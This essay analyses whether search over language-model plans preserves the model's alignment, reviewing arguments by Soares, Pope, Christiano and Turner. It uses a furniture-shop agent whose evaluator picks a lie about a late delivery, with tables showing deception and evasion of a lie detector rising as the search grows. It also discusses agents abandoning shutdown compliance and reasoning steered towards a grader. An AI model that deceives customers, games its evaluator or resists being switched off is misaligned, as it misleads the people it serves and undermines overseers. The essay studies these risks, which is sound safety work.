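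2. The evaluator leaves out some of what the model learned, such as honesty.
3. A larger search examines more candidates, including some that the model rarely proposes.
4. Some of those candidates score well precisely because they are dishonest, or bad in some other way that the evaluator ignores.

Few people defend the inheritance argument in so bare a form, but *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe* comes fairly close. It argues that agents built by repeatedly calling a language model lower that risk because they keep their goals in readable language and behave as people would predict from the agents' beliefs and desires. The argument works best when the model both writes and chooses the plans. If a separate evaluator chooses, the written goal may explain why the model proposed those plans but not why the evaluator picked one of them.

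### Soares and Pope on capabilities and alignment

Nate Soares of MIRI holds something close to the selection argument, though he was writing about AI in general, not tree search. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), he argues that capabilities generalise further than alignment. Many kinds of training push a system towards the same skills of accurate and useful thinking. Soares calls the system's goal a "free parameter" because nothing comparable pulls it towards what the developers want.

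The same MCTS procedure works with any value function. AlexMennen (2018), in *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor*, describes a Go program whose value network rates positions more or less arbitrarily. With enough search, the program would become very good at steering games towards the positions its network rates highly, rather than towards wins.

Soares also predicts a "sharp left turn", when a system's abilities start to work far outside its training but its alignment doesn't keep up. He imagines a company that trains agents to let certain characters remove them from video games. A more capable successor works out that it can't achieve its goals once it is switched off, so it abandons the trained habit. The same reasoning supports the fourth premise of the selection argument. A switched-off agent completes no tasks, so an evaluator that scores only completed tasks will tend to favour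 plans that avoid shutdown, whatever the task.

The full threat combines three claims: capabilities will spread to many domains, alignment techniques that worked before will fail when this happens, and people won't manage to intervene. Someone can accept the selection argument without fully accepting any of these, because it assumes only that the evaluator leaves something out and that the search is large enough to find candidates that score higher as a result.

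Soares's main evidence is human evolution, which selected for reproduction but produced people who invented contraception. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, replies that human abilities leapt because people began passing on what they learned. A brain makes roughly a billion updates in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one, but before culture almost everything an animal learned died with it. Once people could pass on even one part in 10,000 of their learning, knowledge could accumulate about 100,000 times faster than through genes. AI developers don't discard learning on that scale, so Pope sees no reason to expect the same leap in AI.

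*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that this standard would rule out most arguments from comparable cases. *Sharp Left Turn* adds that Soares is making a claim about a mechanism, not just observing that capabilities have generalised more. I think Pope's objection weakens the prediction of a sudden leap, but it doesn't affect the point about the free parameter, which holds for an ordinary Go program.

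Pope also expects alignment techniques to survive most advances in capability. He lists eight techniques, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, and eleven advances, such as better optimisers and models that look up stored text. He expects some interference between them, but thinks ordinary engineering could fix it. None of the eleven advances adds a separate evaluator that chooses between the model's outputs, so the list doesn't cover this case. Pope thinks that architecture barely affects a model's values, while training data affects them a lot. He regards AI systems that refine their own training data as riskier, and a model that trains on the results of its own searches does a version of this.

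Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) continue the complaint about evidence in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, writing that a recent book by Soares and Yudkowsky relies on vague theory, parables and analogies. Researchers can at least test the effect of search directly, by keeping a safety-trained model fixed, varying the evaluator and the search budget, and counting how often the system does something that the model alone would avoid.

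In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, Byrnes (2025) compares the claim that capabilities generalise further than alignment with the opposite claim. He reconciles them partly by how much autonomy or supervision each side assumes, and ends up mostly pessimistic. Supervision also matters for search, because a person who reads each plan before the agent acts is another evaluator, who can notice things that nobody wrote into the score.

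### Ten plans, one of them a lie

Suppose a furniture shop's agent is dealing with a customer whose sofa will arrive two weeks late. The model writes ten plans. Nine are honest, such as offering a discount or lending the customer another sofa. The tenth is to tell the customer that the sofa will arrive on time. The table shows how five evaluators might judge the plans.

| What the evaluator scores | Best honest plan | The lie | Plan chosen |
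|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the customer keeps the order | 70% | 90% | The lie |
| Chance that the customer buys from the shop again | 55% | 10% | Honest |
| Chance of keeping the order, minus 40 points if a learned detector finds a lie | 70% | 50% if detected, 90% if missed | Honest, if the detector works |
| Chance of keeping the order, after an exact check of dates against the shop's records | 70% | Rejected | Honest |
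| How willing the model would be to carry out the plan | High | Low | Honest |

The first evaluator fits the selection argument. The second doesn't mention honesty either, yet it picks an honest plan, because this lie damages the thing it measures. (If the evaluator looked only one day ahead, the lie might do better on the second measure too.)

The exact check works no matter how many plans the search examines, but it only covers dates. A message like "we're working hard to get your sofa to you" contains no date and could mislead the customer just as much.

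How well a learned detector works depends much more on the search budget. Suppose 1% of the model's plans contain the lie, the detector misses 5% of lies at random, and a plan with an undetected lie always outscores the honest plans.

| Plans examined | System lies, no detector | System lies, with the detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 63% | 4.9% |
| 1,000 | practically always | 39% |

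With ten plans and the detector, the system lies half as often as the model would alone. At about 20 plans it lies as often as the model would, and beyond that it lies more. A developer who tested the system with ten plans per customer and then raised the number to 1,000 would see a safety improvement turn into a serious problem, even though neither the model nor the evaluator had changed.

The inheritance argument works well at small search budgets if training has made bad proposals very rare. If 1 proposal in a million were bad instead of 1 in 100, the system without a detector would lie to about one customer in 100,000 with ten plans, and to about one in 1,000 with 1,000 plans. The argument's first premise therefore has to include how rare bad proposals are compared with the size of the search.

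### Refusals, preferences and small steps

A model can be honest by refusing to write a lie, or by preferring an honest plan when it compares one with a dishonest plan. Refusal better supports the argument that a search system inherits its model's dispositions, because the evaluator can't select a lie that the model never writes.

A model's preference has much less effect on the system's behavior when the evaluator makes the choice. A person asked to list ten ways of handling a late delivery might include "say nothing and hope" to complete the list, with no intention of doing it. A language model may do the same. Suppose it includes a lie in 30% of its lists but would lie to only 1% of customers if it handled them itself. With the first evaluator, which picks the lie whenever it is listed, the system lies to 30% of customers even though the model still prefers honesty, because that preference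 plays no part in the final choice.

If the model also has to carry out the plan, it may refuse at that stage. If it refuses to write the false message 80% of the time, and the system then falls back on an honest plan, the rate of false messages drops from 30% to 6%. This protection depends on the model's input showing that the message is false. If one call asks for a polite template saying that an order is on schedule, and another program sends the template to this customer, the model has little reason to refuse.

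Choosing step by step creates a different problem, because steps that are each acceptable can be unacceptable together. Suppose the agent sends the customer four messages, and the model has a 10% chance of leaving one awkward detail out of each. No single omission amounts to a lie, but all four together leave the customer believing that the sofa will arrive on time.

| Method | Chance of all four omissions |
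|---|---|
| The model alone | 0.01% |
| Best of 10 complete conversations | 0.1% |
| Best of 10 candidates for each message | 18% |

These figures apply if the evaluator favours the omissions and, in the last row, can recognise their advantage before the conversation ends. The increase is an example of the k^T effect. The third premise of the inheritance argument fails here even if every message the model writes is acceptable by itself. A disposition against lying offers little protection because no message triggers it. The model would need a disposition to track what the customer has come to believe, and that disposition would need to influence the search's choice.

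### Christiano on thinking longer

In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017), alignment researcher Paul Christiano suggests that a modified version of AlphaGo Zero's training loop could make a system more capable while preserving its alignment. This version would replace the search with other ways of improving the policy. For instance, a question-answering model could split a hard question into parts, answer each one, and combine the answers. The model would then learn to give the combined answer directly.

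If each improvement preserves alignment, the loop could produce a system that is both powerful and aligned. Christiano doesn't think MCTS would preserve alignment if someone used it to pursue a simple goal in the real world. Letting the model "think longer" might preserve it, if the model is already disposed to be aligned in some sense.

This is a more careful version of the inheritance argument. When the model thinks longer, it both proposes the plans and judges between them, so its preference for honest plans can affect the choice, as with the last evaluator in the sofa example. But the model can still misjudge a plan, and more thinking may only help it justify the mistake. The nearest current equivalent is a long chain of thought, and o3's broken promises show that reinforcement learning can direct such reasoning towards what a grader would reward.

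The training half of the loop can be just as important. Suppose the search again uses the first evaluator and ten plans, from a model that proposes the lie 1% of the time, and training then makes the model propose lies exactly as often as the search chose them.

| Round | Model proposes the lie | Search chooses the lie |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 9.6% |
| 2 | 9.6% | 63% |
| 3 | 63% | practically always |

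After the third round of training, the model would lie even without search. Its dispositions would again match the system's behaviour, but only because training had replaced the original dispositions with the evaluator's preference. Anyone who argues that such a system inherits its model's dispositions has to specify which round's model they mean.

AlexMennen points out that search can improve alignment as well as weaken it. If AlphaGo Zero's value network overrates a bad position, the search moves towards it, but the positions that follow turn out worse than predicted, so the estimate comes down. Training the network to imitate the search loses a little of both skill and alignment. Repeating the search and imitation steps works in Go because each search gains more than the imitation loses.

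As a commenter on Christiano's post observed, that correction depends on every game having a winner, and a model that relies only on its own evaluations has no such signal. In the shop, the equivalent signal would be customers' complaints and returns after the sofa arrives late. A system trained on these could learn that the lie was a poor plan, but if it trained on conversations with a simulated customer who never finds out, more rounds would only make the lie more common.

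### Turner on values and graders

The alignment researcher Alex Turner rejects a common version of the selection argument. In the forum discussion *Will capabilities generalise more*, another participant argued that almost any feedback on a difficult task selects for capability, while human approval is a poor stand-in for what people want and will fail under enough optimisation. Turner replied that the trained model doesn't have to pursue the feedback as a target. If a developer penalises a model whenever it lies, training weakens whatever produced the lie, so the model may become honest without acquiring any goal about the penalty.

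This is a good reply about training, and it supports the first premise of the inheritance argument, because imperfect feedback can still produce an honest model. It doesn't help with an evaluator that runs during a search, because the program picks the option with the highest score, which makes the score the target by construction.

Turner has a separate objection to building agents around such a score. He compares a child who cares about doing whatever his mother would rate as hard work with one who cares about working hard. The first has a reason to look for ways to fool her. The second notices that his friends' talk about video games will distract him in class, and walks away. The second child's values affect which plans he thinks of, and he has no use for a plan that only looks like hard work.

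Choosing the best of several plans doesn't by itself make an agent like the first child. Turner objects to agents whose main aim is a high score. In the sofa example, a model disposed to help the customer writes an undetected lie in about 1 plan in 2,000. With the same evaluator and budget, a model trained to write whatever the evaluator scores highest might do so in half of its plans, and a search over ten of them would then almost always return a lie. A more capable model makes the second system worse, because it is better at finding lies the detector misses.

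The distinction is less clear for large searches. A search over 1,000 plans from the well-meaning model still returns a lie 39% of the time, although no part of the system was trying to fool the detector. Turner accepts a version of this point and advises against any design that requires someone to grade every possible plan correctly.

Critics reply that this moves the difficulty elsewhere. Someone has to give the second child the right values, and the attempt could produce a child who values difficult work for its own sake, takes harder and harder courses, and fails them. Considering just two or three plans is safe only if whatever produced them was good. Critics also argue that an evaluator only has to withstand the plans this particular agent can find, so it doesn't have to be perfect. Developers can leave its criteria open so that it favours plans that help people work out what they want,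 whereas a developer who instils values has to decide on them first.

Turner answers that values tolerate mistakes better than a maximised score does. People love their parents imperfectly and still treat them well, but one badly overrated plan can ruin a search over all plans. The critics agree that small gaps in an agent's values may do little harm, but they worry that the agent may value the wrong kind of thing. If training accidentally rewards pictures of diamonds along with real diamonds, the agent may put all its ability into producing pictures.

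I think the critics are right that neither design avoids the problem of specifying what people want. But Turner's distinction still matters for a developer who has an honest model and an imperfect detector. The developer can include the detector's verdict in a score that the search maximises, as above, or use the detector only to veto plans and let the model choose among the rest. If the model chose at random from the plans that passed, the system would lie about once in 2,000 times at any search budget, and less often if the model's preference for honesty affected its choice. The shop would lose orders, since an average honest plan keeps fewer customers than the best one.
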